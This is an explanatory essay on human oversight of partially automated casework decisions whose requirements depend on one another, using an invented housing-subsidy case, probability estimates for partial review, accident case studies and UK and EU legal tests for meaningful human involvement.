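# Human oversight of automated decisions whose parts depend on one another

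## Interdependent cases and the ways to divide them between people and machines

Public authorities, hospitals and insurers decide whether a person receives a benefit, may stay in a country or gets a certain treatment. Each decision depends on requirements, which are the conditions or questions to settle before the case can close, such as an applicant's income or household size. In many offices, a machine now does some of this work and people do the rest, which is called partial automation. Because machines can make errors, lawmakers and managers usually ask for human oversight, in which a person watches the system and steps in when it goes wrong. Oversight is hard to do well when the requirements of a case affect one another, because checking one requirement may then reveal very little about the decision.

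An invented application for a housing subsidy shows the difficulty on a small scale. A couple earns 24,000 a year, and their adult son, who lives with them for part of the year, earns 9,000. The scheme limits combined household income to 27,000 for two people and 35,000 for three. Officials could reasonably disagree about whether the son belongs to the household, but the family qualifies either way. Its income is 33,000 against a limit of 35,000 if he counts, and 24,000 against a limit of 27,000 if he does not.

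Now suppose that a system takes the son's wages from tax records for the address, but takes the size of the household from the application form, where the couple listed only themselves. It compares 33,000 with 27,000 and refuses the subsidy. An official who checks the income adds 24,000 to 9,000, gets 33,000 and finds no fault. A colleague who checks the limit looks up the figure for two people, gets 27,000 and also finds no fault. The family still loses a subsidy that it should have on any reading of the rules.

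Let h stand for the people who count as the household, I(h) for their income and L(h) for the limit that applies to them. The scheme pays when I(h) ≤ L(h), with the same h on both sides. The system worked out I for three people and L for two. Checking I can confirm that the income is right for three people, and checking L can confirm that the limit is right for two, but neither check tests whether the two households are the same. This is a cross-part error, in which each part looks right alone but the parts don't fit together. An official could catch it without deciding where the son belongs, but only by comparing whom each figure covers.

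The same mismatch can also favour an applicant. A couple earning 28,000, with the same son, is over the limit whether he is left out entirely (28,000 against 27,000) or counted for both household size and income (37,000 against 35,000). A system that counts him for size but ignores his wages compares 28,000 with 35,000 and pays. The couple then has little reason to appeal, though a refused family may do so.

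### What makes a case interdependent

A case is interdependent if the right answer on one requirement depends on the answers to others. The idea comes from older work in legal theory and in the study of complex systems.

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1978) asked which tasks are unsuited to courts in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, a paper he first circulated in 1957. His answer was "polycentric", or many-centred, tasks, a concept he took from Michael Polanyi. In one example, a Mrs Timken left her paintings to two museums in equal shares without saying which should go where. If one museum gets the Renoir, it may want the Cézanne less and the Bellows more, so nobody can assign any one painting without considering the others. Fuller also compared such tasks to a spider web. Pulling one strand changes the tension throughout the web, and pulling twice as hard creates a different pattern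 of tension rather than doubling the tension in each strand.

A task is polycentric because its parts depend on one another, not because it has many of them. Fuller considered the idea of courts that set all prices. He granted that this would affect a huge number of people, but thought it more fundamental that each possible award would have its own set of repercussions. Similarly, in casework, a claim with forty requirements may be easy to check piece by piece if none of them affects another, whereas two interdependent requirements are enough to cause an error in the housing claim. Fuller also insisted that the distinction is a matter of degree, and that almost every problem before a court has polycentric elements, some of them concealed. For example, a court may find a railway negligent for not building an underpass at one crossing. If the other crossings are no different, the ruling implies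 that the railway should build underpasses along the whole line, and more people might die building them than the underpasses would save. The court has no good way to bring that out in a suit between one injured person and the railway.

Fuller was concerned with whether the people affected could still take a meaningful part by presenting proofs and arguments, which is somewhat different from the concern of someone checking a machine. The Timken paintings can also be divided in many acceptable ways, while the housing claim has one right result, which a person with both figures can find in a minute. So the examples give good reason to doubt that anyone can judge the parts separately, but much less reason to doubt that a person can judge the whole. Fuller himself thought managers could solve polycentric problems by direction and parties could solve them by contract.

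Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, asked when it is safe to study parts separately. His answer was the nearly decomposable system, in which the interactions among subsystems are weak but not negligible. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between its rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If temperatures start out uneven, the cubicles within any one room are almost equally warm after a few hours, though the rooms may still differ widely. After several days the whole building is nearly uniform. Each room therefore behaves almost independently of the others in the short run. In the long run the other rooms affect it only in aggregate, and one thermometer per room is enough to track the whole building.

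Simon's second example bears even more directly on checking. A safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each. Someone who tries combinations blindly should expect to need about fifty billion billion attempts. If the safe is defective, so that each dial clicks at its correct setting, about five hundred will do, because the burglar can set each dial and then leave it alone. Anyone who checks a case part by part is likewise relying on being able to tell whether each part is right without looking at the others. In the housing claim, 33,000 and 27,000 each pass when checked separately, but the combination is wrong.

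A group of requirements is separable, or in Simon's terms a room with good walls, if someone can settle it correctly without looking at the rest of the case. Suppose the housing scheme also requires applicants to live in the district. An official could probably confirm the address on its own, but income and household size belong in the same group because anyone who settles one needs to see the other.

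The building is an imperfect analogy for casework, however. Near-decomposability is an approximation, and Simon noted that how many systems qualify depends on how good an approximation one insists on. Ignoring a little heat that leaks through a wall gives a temperature that is slightly off, but eligibility rules have thresholds, so ignoring a single link between two requirements can turn a yes into a no. Even when a type of case has few links, someone therefore has to know what each of them can change.

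Simon also observed that an outline has room for the relations among the main parts of a thing and the relations inside each part. It has no place for how a piece of one part relates to a piece of another, so that detail tends to get lost. A summary sheet with one line for income and one for the limit is this kind of outline. It puts the son's wages under one heading and his absence under the other. Machines often prepare such an extract (a summary, score or selection from the case file) for the person who is supposed to check them.

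### Dividing the work by stage, by requirement or by case

A division by stage has the machine prepare the case for a person to decide. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens) gives a standard description of the stages, which are acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. A housing office might let software collect the records, add up the income and look up the limit, and leave the choice to an official. Public bodies often work this way. *When is a decision automated* (Palmiotto, 2024) describes migration and asylum systems that assist human decision-makers without replacing them entirely.

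Preparing a case already involves making decisions. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, notes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that what a decision-support system shows its user often reflects intermediate steps and choices the system has already made. If the official accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. In the housing office, the official receives two figures and a recommendation to refuse, all of which already contain the cross-part error.

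In a division by requirement, software decides some of the questions in a case and people decide the others. Suppose software determines a family's income while an official telephones the family to determine who lives there. The official reasonably concludes that the son has moved out and records a household of two, but the software has already counted his wages. The application is then refused, even though neither the official nor the software made a mistake in their own part of the case.

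Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, describe a broader family of arrangements, which they call complementary. A person and a machine work side by side, each doing the tasks it does better, and their results are combined by aggregation or coordination. Their example is breast cancer screening, where software flags likely abnormalities and a radiologist makes the clinical judgment. But the radiologist also looks at the image and considers the patient's history, so the two contributions overlap. This overlap, which a strict division by requirement removes, gives the radiologist a chance to notice a bad fit.

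EDPS warns more generally of the "MABA-MABA trap", which is to assume that the strengths of people and machines will combine well without further effort. The name comes from a list that Paul Fitts introduced in the 1950s of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". EDPS gives the Boeing 737 MAX as an example. Boeing expected an automatic system to handle routine stabiliser adjustments and pilots to handle the rest, but the pilots had little training on the system and struggled to override it, which contributed to two fatal crashes. In interdependent casework, the contributions of people and machines can also fail to combine well when neither has made an error.

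Case routing divides the work by case, sending each one whole to either a machine or a person. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) lists a version of it among common design patterns, in which people take the cases that the machine cannot do reliably. Case routing is attractive for interdependent cases because whoever gets a case gets all of its requirements together.

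Dividing cases this way still requires a means of identifying those that should go to a person. EDPS wants a welfare eligibility system to alert an official, and hand over control where necessary, when a claimant's circumstances are unclear, for instance when income records conflict with declared income. But it lists the belief that systems will do this by themselves as a common false assumption. A system may detect high uncertainty and still have no mechanism for passing the case on. The housing system might not register any uncertainty, since both of its figures are correct for what they cover. It would route the claim to a person only if a designer had programmed it to compare the number of earners in the tax records with the number of people on the form.

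### Approval, monitoring and review afterwards

An office chooses how to divide the work and, separately, when a person can step in. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output and intervene when risks require it. They judge its effectiveness by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so on their account a person's presence alone does not make oversight effective.

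When approval is required before a decision, no refusal letter leaves the housing office until an official signs it. With monitoring, the letters go out by default, but the official can stop them. Baum and Laux compare the approval requirement to a gate and the power of veto to a switch. The two can look similar in a busy office, but if the official does nothing, the letter waits under the approval requirement, whereas the refusal takes effect under monitoring.

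Review after a decision takes effect comes too late to change that decision and can only shape later ones. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), for example, tutors read the logs of students' conversations with an AI system and give feedback on its answers. Baum and Laux point out that if an office holds a batch of decisions until someone has reviewed them, however long that takes, the reviewer can still prevent a wrong one. They also describe an even earlier form of control, in which people set limits on what the system may do and revise them with experience. A rule against automatic refusal whenever earners outnumber listed household members would have saved the family its subsidy.

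Offices that make many decisions often review only a sample. EDPS lists two drawbacks. Harm may already have happened by the time a reviewer sees the case, and errors affecting people outside the sample may go unnoticed. But review over longer periods has the advantage that it can draw on aggregate data. Gaube and colleagues distinguish this systemic oversight from real-time oversight of single outputs. An analyst with a year of housing refusals might notice how many went to couples with working adult children, a pattern that an official with one file may not see.

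Researchers disagree about how much a mandatory sign-off is worth. Baum and Laux consider a person who must sign off part of the decision process, even if the sign-off is routine, because no decision takes effect without it. Chiodo and colleagues focus on whether the person's answer can change the result. They describe someone who can only accept or halt as "trivially monitoring". They rate this below a single real choice at the end, and below repeated exchange, in which the machine asks the person questions along the way and uses the answers. Repeated exchange suits the housing claim well because the system could ask once whether the son belongs to the household and use the reply for both the income and the limit. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that such exchange tires people and makes it harder to establish afterwards who was responsible for what.

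None of these positions in the process determines how much of the case the person has studied. For example, an official who must confirm the household size before the system can proceed is, by Baum and Laux's definition, a necessary link in the whole decision, even though the official has looked at only one requirement. Baum and Laux add that the right causal position is not sufficient, and that people also need the capacity, information and authority to use it. Approval, monitoring and later review can each be either a partial review, in which a person checks some parts of a case without studying the others, or a full-case review, in which the person has studied all the material that bears on the decision. The difference also matters for legal tests of meaningful human involvement. EDPS (2026) advises matching oversight to the level of risk, with more formal and robust processes where the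 risk to people is high.

Even a reviewer who has the whole file may rely too much on the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine despite other available evidence. A definition quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, separates errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, where they overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. Both appeared in the experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, where correct computer support cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. The size of the effect in ordinary work is less certain. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not, with weaker evidence where experts did tasks from their own jobs. Some people make the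 opposite mistake and reject a system's suggestions on principle, as Barot (2024) notes in *Human supervision, hybrid decisions*.

### Four views of what oversight requires

There are four main views of what a person should do when a machine has handled some or all of an interdependent case. The first is that partial review is not oversight, because nobody can tell from part of a case whether the decision is right. The second is that oversight works if the reviewer has the whole case and the time and authority to decide it differently. The third is that designers can restructure cases into separable groups of requirements, which people can check one at a time. The fourth is that people should stop sharing single cases with machines, and should either take whole cases through case routing or oversee the system as a whole. One way to oversee the system is a re-decision audit, in which a person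 decides a sample of cases afresh from the full file and someone compares the results with the machine's.

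## The view that checking part of a decision is not oversight

Two kinds of argument support the view that partial review is not oversight. The first is mathematical and shows that someone who reviews only some parts of a decision could find few of the errors that involve more than one part, even with perfect attention. The second is institutional and draws on research into how people and agencies behave once a machine does much of the work.

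### How many errors a partial reviewer can find

Suppose a case has 12 requirements and an official studies 3 of them. The official catches every error in those 3 but knows nothing about the other 9. If the decision contains one error, which affects only one requirement and is equally likely to be in any of the 12, the official has a 25% chance of finding it.

A cross-part error is much harder to find. The error in the housing refusal lay between the income and the limit, so only someone who looked at both could find it. Twelve requirements make 66 pairs, and an official who has studied three of them can check 3 of those pairs. If the error is equally likely to lie in any pair, the official's chance of finding it is 3 in 66, or 4.5%. Studying six requirements raises the chance to 15 in 66, or 23%. The table's figures are upper limits because they assume a perfectly attentive official.

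| Requirements studied, out of 12 | Chance of finding an error in one requirement | Pairs covered, out of 66 | Chance of finding an error between two requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 3 | 4.5% |
| 6 | 50% | 15 | 23% |
| 9 | 75% | 36 | 55% |
| 11 | 92% | 55 | 83% |

In general, an official who studies k of n requirements covers C(k,2)/C(n,2) of the pairs, where C(n,2) = n(n − 1)/2 is the number of pairs among n things. This share simplifies to k/n × (k − 1)/(n − 1). For a pair picked at random, the first fraction is the chance that the official has studied the first requirement, and the second fraction is the chance that, if so, they have also studied the second. When a case has many requirements, the second fraction is close to k/n, so the share is roughly (k/n)². This approximation gives 6.25% both for 3 requirements out of 12, where the true share is 4.5%, and for 30 out of 120,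 where the true share is 6.1%.

The same formula is standard in the study of networks. *Dirichlet Meets Horvitz and Thompson* (2025) describes a design in which a researcher selects some members of a network at random and observes a link only if both of its ends are selected. Every link then has the same chance of being observed, whatever the shape of the network. In a real case, perhaps only some of the 66 pairs can go wrong, but an official who picks three requirements at random still has a 4.5% chance of covering any particular pair. The figure therefore holds if errors fall evenly across the pairs or if the official chooses at random.

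Sharing the work among several people can leave most pairs of requirements unchecked. If four officials each study a different three requirements, they cover all 12 and can find every error that affects only one. But each official covers 3 pairs, so together they cover 12 of the 66, or 18%. The office could truthfully report that a person had checked every requirement, although nobody had compared the requirements in the other 54 pairs. The housing claim went wrong this way, because one official checked the income and another checked the limit.

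Some errors show up only when someone compares three requirements together. Twelve requirements form 220 groups of three, so an official who has studied three requirements has covered one group, less than half a percent of the total.

Suppose an office makes 1,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong. Half of the wrong decisions contain an error in a single requirement, and the other half contain a mismatch between two. An official who studies 3 of the 12 requirements in every file finds about 15 of the errors at best, about 13 of them in a single requirement. The other 85 wrong decisions go out with the official's approval, and the error rate falls from 10% to 8.5%. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and by that standard the official has achieved something. This kind of partial review is therefore weak but not worthless. The example gives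 a stronger reason to doubt that the official's approval shows whether a particular decision is right.

Even these figures may be too generous, because they assume that an official who studies a requirement can tell whether the answer is right. In an interdependent case, the official may not be able to tell without the rest of the file. An official looking only at the couple's application form would see a household of two and have no reason to doubt it.

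However, officials rarely choose what to check at random. Suppose that household size affects each of the other 11 requirements and that there are no other links. An official who studies household size and two other requirements covers 2 of the 11 links, or 18%, while one who studies any three requirements other than household size covers none. An official who knows where the links are can therefore do several times better than the formula predicts, and one who chooses badly can do worse.

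### When the requirements fall into separate groups

Partial review loses its disadvantage if the case divides into independent groups and each official studies whole groups. Suppose the 12 requirements form 4 separate groups of 3, and the three in each group all depend on one another. Each group contains 3 pairs, so only 12 pairs in the whole case can go wrong. An official who studies one group covers 25% of the requirements and 3 of the 12 pairs, which is also 25%. Studying two groups covers 50% of both, and four officials who take one group each can find every error in the case.

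These gains depend on choosing whole groups. An official who takes one requirement from each of three groups also studies a quarter of the case, but covers none of the 12 pairs. Choosing three requirements at random brings the chance of finding a cross-part error back to 4.5%. An office that assigns checks by convenience, for instance by giving one person all the documents from one source, could easily split the groups without realising it.

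The groups also have to be actually separable. If one in five cross-part errors involves parts from different groups, an official who studies one complete group finds 20% of cross-part errors instead of 25%. Four officials who each study a different group find 80% in total, and none of them can find the rest. An office might accept missing those errors in decisions about small payments but not in decisions about asylum claims.

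The pair-counting argument therefore counts against checks that separate interdependent requirements. It doesn't count against having a person fully settle a group of requirements that is separable from the rest, such as the address requirement in the housing scheme. How often real cases divide this cleanly is an empirical question.

### Why reviewers miss errors they could have found

The calculations so far assume perfect attention, which real reviewers don't have. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official papers that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions a machine makes alone, 14 stress that people must keep their discretion, and 7 require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that most of the evidence is against all three approaches,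 because people cannot reliably do the job these policies give them.

Some of Green's evidence concerns people who trust machines too much. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. But people also overrule machines when they shouldn't. Judges in several parts of the United States often detained defendants whose risk scores favoured release, and they were often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. Requiring officials to disagree with the machine more often would not solve this problem, since many disagreements make decisions worse. Explanations of the machine's output don't reliably help either, and in some studies they led people to trust wrong recommendations more.

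This evidence is mostly about reliance and judgment, not interdependence. A judge with a risk score can usually consider the rest of the defendant's case and may still misuse the score, so Green's findings are as much of a problem for full-case review as for partial review. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) raises a similar concern about public agencies. In Spatola's research, people who received direct answers from a system came to rely on it more over time, and were then worse at detecting even obvious errors. Those errors were in plain view, so showing people more of the file might not have helped.

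One part of Green's argument does concern interdependence. In experiments with simulated bail and sentencing decisions, seeing a risk score led judges, law students and members of the public to give more weight to risk and less to other considerations without realising it. This weakens a common reason policymakers have for wanting a person to have the final word, which is that the person will consider something important the algorithm leaves out. If the same effect occurs in casework, a machine's answer on one requirement can affect how a person judges the others. An official who sees an income of 33,000 beside a recommendation to refuse may think less carefully about who lives in the house.

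Courts have assumed that people can limit an algorithm's influence on their decisions. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, as long as the score informed the sentence without determining it. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useless if it may never change a sentence, and that judges cannot limit an influence they don't notice. If an algorithm omits something essential, Green wants the agency to add it or stop using the algorithm. Green also wants agencies to justify their systems publicly before adopting them.

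Green also argues that judging a prediction is harder than making one, since agencies adopt algorithms partly because they predict better than people do. This seems right for a forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend, which nobody can verify at the time. The argument is less convincing for rules that a person can apply. In the housing claim, for example, anyone who has both figures and knows whom each covers can show that the refusal is wrong.

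*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) warns against treating human review as a fixed multiplier, which is a reason not to combine the two arguments by multiplying the 4.5% by some typical rate of human attention. How many errors people detect depends on how common the errors are, how heavy the workload is, what incentives reviewers have and what information comes with the output. The effect of rarity could be serious here. In the office with 1,000 decisions, an official who studies three requirements per file could find at most about two cross-part errors, and someone who finds mismatches so rarely may stop looking for them.

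### Failures between components, and who takes the blame

Research on accidents comes closer to the idea of a cross-part error. The legal paper *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) uses the MABA-MABA trap, which the EDPS also warns about, to explain why so many rules on human involvement fail. Lawmakers add a person to make up for the machine's weaknesses but pay little attention to how the two will interact.

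One of their examples is the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John McCain and another ship, which killed ten sailors. The destroyer's new navigation system had proved prone to errors, so the captain used it in manual mode. The captain did not know that this removed several safeguards and let helmsmen transfer steering control between stations without realising it. A notice on the screen showed which station had control, but the type was so small that neither of the two helmsmen noticed it was the wrong one. The ship turned unexpectedly and seemed impossible to steer. Checking whether each helmsman could steer would not have revealed the problem, which lay in the relation between the stations.

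*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a similar failure on Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose, although pilots recover from a stall by lowering it. The angle of the wings to the oncoming air eventually became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned, and raising the nose silenced it.

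Elish connects this to how regulators certify autopilots. They certify the autopilot as software, and consider it to be working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. No certificate covers how the pilot and autopilot interact. A housing office could make the same mistake by testing its software on income calculations and training its officials on household rules, without testing whether the software and officials produce correct decisions together.

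These accidents show that a whole system can fail even when every component meets its own standard. They are weaker evidence about how often this happens in casework. In the accidents, people and equipment depended on one another, whereas in casework the requirements of a legal decision do. The pilots of Flight 447 also had only minutes to respond, while an official with a housing file can usually stop, ask for a document and telephone the applicant.

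The person closest to such a failure often takes the blame for it. Elish calls that person a moral crumple zone, because they absorb blame and protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water because they thought there was too much water in the system. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage began the accident.

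Partial review can put an official in a similar position. Someone who signs off a case after studying three of its twelve requirements may have to answer for the whole decision, including 63 pairs of requirements they never compared. Green describes this happening after police in Detroit wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigation, and the companies behind the system blamed the people who used it. Yet the chief had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective could have investigated more carefully, but had not chosen the system.

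Elish studied how the public and the press assign blame, particularly in the United States, rather than who is legally liable. The pattern is not universal. When a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, most of the blame went to its manufacturer. The technicians could not see the fault, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the accidents became public. Elish expects people to become moral crumple zones mainly immediately after a highly publicised accident. Wrong benefit decisions tend to come to light slowly, which may give officials some protection, but a signature on each file makes it easy to find someone to blame.

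The legal scholars do not conclude that people should be removed from these systems. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles a person might have, only one of which includes correcting errors. A person may also give reasons for a decision, treat the applicant with dignity, slow the process down or take responsibility. An official who interviews a family about who lives in the house could do some of these things well without studying the rest of the claim. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state which role they intend. An agency that says its officials are there to correct wrong decisions needs to show that they see enough of each case to recognise one.

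### Whether a partial check still catches gross errors

Defenders of partial review can reply that many machine errors are easy to spot, and that even a quick look by a person prevents a great deal of harm. The best evidence comes from Michigan, where the state used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of unemployment benefit fraud. The system sent them automatic questionnaires, often to mailboxes that nobody was checking, and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds if they didn't answer. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit found 93% of the fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed.

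The improvement may be greater than it looks. Suppose the reviewers received the same mix of cases, with 93 false accusations for every 7 true ones, and dropped only false ones. To bring the false share down to 44%, they would have to drop all but five or six of the 93. But the two sets of cases may well have differed in other ways, so the real effect could be much smaller. The audit figures also don't show how much of each file the reviewers studied. An agency still has a serious problem if 44% of its accusations are false.

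A second piece of evidence comes from child welfare. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined how staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a tool that scores the risk to children when someone reports possible neglect or abuse. Even Green, who doubts most human oversight, acknowledges that the staff overrode many of the tool's errors. After the county introduced the tool, a larger share of the families that staff chose to investigate went on to receive services, according to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*. But the staff had discretion over the whole decision whether to investigate, so their success supports giving reviewers the means to judge a case for themselves more than it supports checking one requirement.

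The housing claim shows that the reply is only partly right. If the system records the couple's earnings as 240,000 instead of 24,000, an official who checks only the income will see the mistake at once and save the family's subsidy. Partial review is well worth the time if agencies' systems make many such errors.

A partial check can catch a harmless error and miss one that decides the case. In the mismatch that the system actually made, the income of 33,000 is 22% above the limit of 27,000. Neither figure looks unusual and the case looks like an ordinary refusal, but the family loses the whole subsidy because of the error. If the system had instead counted only the couple and overstated their earnings by 500, an official who checked the income would have found the mistake, even though it didn't affect the result, because 24,500 is still under 27,000.

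An alert official might still do better. The income calculation includes the son's wages, so an official checking it could wonder whether the limit also allows for a third person. To find out, they would have to look at the household size, and would then be checking how two requirements fit together. The partial check would have worked by prompting a wider one, which requires an official who knows the link exists and has the time and permission to follow it up.

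The kind of check matters as well as how much of the file it covers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw an AI system writing software. They were confident in their oversight but missed defects with no visible sign of failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault. Adding up the income again is a generic check, whereas asking which people each figure covers is a specific check that would expose the mismatch.

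If the housing scheme had 12 requirements, an official who picked two at random would have a 1 in 66 chance of choosing the two that the system had mismatched. An official instructed to compare the people whose income was counted with the people used to set the limit would find the error every time, with the same amount of reading. But the instructions help only with links that someone has already identified. If the scheme also had a rule that depended on both the length of the tenancy and the date when the son moved in, and nobody had listed that pair, the official could follow the instructions perfectly and still approve a wrong decision.

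## The view that oversight works if the reviewer has the whole case

The simplest remedy for links that nobody has listed is to give the official the whole file, enough time to study it and the authority to decide differently. Data protection regulators broadly take this view. They accept that human checks are often token, and try to prevent this by setting conditions a check must meet to count.

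### The UK test of meaningful human involvement

On 31 March 2026, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, now the Information Commission's Office), published a detailed draft test for meaningful human involvement in automated decision-making (ADM). Its *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) explains changes that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made to the UK's version of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Special rules apply if a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone and no person was meaningfully involved in making it. Refusing housing support has a legal effect, so the housing office needs to know whether its official's part in the refusal is meaningful.

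The ICO gives five criteria. The person should:

- review the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

Only the criterion on data and factors concerns how much of the case the person has looked at. The list, which the ICO calls non-exhaustive, doesn't include having enough time to do the work.

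The human involvement must come before the office applies the decision. Designing the system doesn't count, because it happens long before anyone makes a claim. Neither does entering data, which matters for offices that divide cases by requirement. An official might phone the family, determine who lives in the house and type the answer into the system. If the software then decides the claim, the decision is still solely automated, even though it depended on the official's answer.

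The ICO wants a person to apply the criteria to every decision and the organisation to keep a record of what that person did. It considers ad hoc spot checks insufficient because they leave some decisions without human involvement, not because they find too few errors. A good review of one family's claim does not involve a person in the decision on the next family's claim.

Under that reasoning, a manager could switch to a weaker method of review and appear more compliant. In the office with 1,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong, and 12 requirements in each, reading 3 requirements in every file takes about as much work as reading all 12 in 250 files. A perfectly attentive official would find about 15 of the wrong decisions the first way and about 25 the second way, if the 250 files were chosen at random. The ICO expressly rejects reading only a sample of the files, but it has no equally plain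 rule against reading a small part of every file.

The ICO could reply that an official who reads 3 requirements out of 12 has not taken the relevant data into account, so neither method passes. It could add that 750 families get no review under spot checks. Both replies are reasonable, but the first depends on how strictly one reads the criterion on data and factors.

The wording of the guidance may still change. The consultation closed on 29 May, according to the ICO's consultation page (2026). Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the ICO expected to finish in the summer, but the ICO's *Technology*, a list of guidance in development, later gave the date as winter 2026. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still listed the guidance as forthcoming, and no final version had appeared by early December. A statutory code of practice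 is due to follow, but Mondaq does not expect it to take effect before 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account where it is relevant, so it will have more legal force than the guidance.

### Human intervention after a decision

If the housing office lets software decide alone, it must instead give the family the safeguards listed in the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026). The office must give them information about the decision, let them put their side, provide human intervention if they ask for it and let them contest the result.

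The ICO warns organisations not to confuse human intervention with human involvement. Involvement happens while the office is deciding, and it determines whether the special rules apply. Intervention happens after software has decided alone, and only if the person affected asks for it. The office then has one month to act, or up to three if the request is complex. Spot checks don't satisfy this safeguard either, because the family doesn't request them.

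For a review after a refusal, the ICO says in its draft that the organisation should provide all the relevant data and original facts that the system used, and that the reviewer should also consider any new evidence from the person affected. An official with the original tax records would see three earners where the application form lists two people. The draft therefore supports opening the underlying records more clearly after a refusal than before one, although only the earlier review could spare the family the refusal.

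Intervention also depends on someone suspecting an error. Even the refused family might not ask for a review if their letter only states that their income is over the limit. The ICO wants the explanation to cover the factors that contributed to the decision, and recommends systems with an audit trail of the key decision points. A letter that listed the three earners and the two household members would let the family find the mismatch themselves, since they know the whole case better than anyone in the office.

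The ICO also tells organisations to track how often reviewers change decisions, because frequent changes may indicate a faulty system. This is useful as long as managers remember that the figures leave out everyone who didn't ask for a review.

### How the other standards compare

The EU's data protection authorities set an earlier version of the test in joint guidelines in 2018. They asked for a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. In more detailed guidance from 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, asks organisations to ensure that the reviewer weighs all relevant factors and has both enough time and the authority to reach a different result.

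This differs from the UK draft in two ways. First, the Dutch authority mentions time. An official with full authority but only three minutes per file can't do much with it. Second, the UK draft limits what the reviewer must consider to the data and factors on which the decision was based. Suppose the housing applicants attached a lease showing that their son had moved out in March, but the software cannot read attachments. The lease played no part in the software's decision, so a UK official could satisfy the literal wording without opening it. A Dutch official who skipped it would have missed a relevant factor.

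California's rules resemble the Dutch guidance on this point. The state's privacy agency regulates technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as housing, lending, employment and healthcare. The rules do not apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover businesses, so they would not apply to a public housing office.

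Article 14 of the EU AI Act instead obliges providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override the output or stop the system. The high-risk uses in Annex III include decisions on public benefits and asylum. The duties for these uses were originally due to apply from August 2026, but National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* gives the date as 2 December 2027.

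Almost everything in Article 14 concerns how well the person overseeing the system understands it. An official could know exactly how the housing software works and when it tends to fail, and still not know that this family has a son. Understanding the software would help if it often counted people differently for income and for household size, but not with an unusual fact that appears only in the file.

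The 2025 EDPS paper comes closer to the problem by warning that a system's output already contains intermediate choices. An official who receives a summary may therefore need to examine how the system arrived at it. The paper explains how oversight goes wrong and gives advice on improving it, but it does not provide a legal test for particular decisions.

### When a score already amounts to the decision

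An office that divides its work by stage usually assumes that the decision happens at the last stage, where the human reviewer is. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected a version of that assumption in December 2023, in case C-634/21, which concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision.

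The Court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank almost always refused a consumer loan if the score was too low. The Court of Justice was also concerned that protection would have a gap if only the bank's refusal counted as the automated decision. SCHUFA would then escape the rules on automated decisions, and the bank usually couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how it was calculated.

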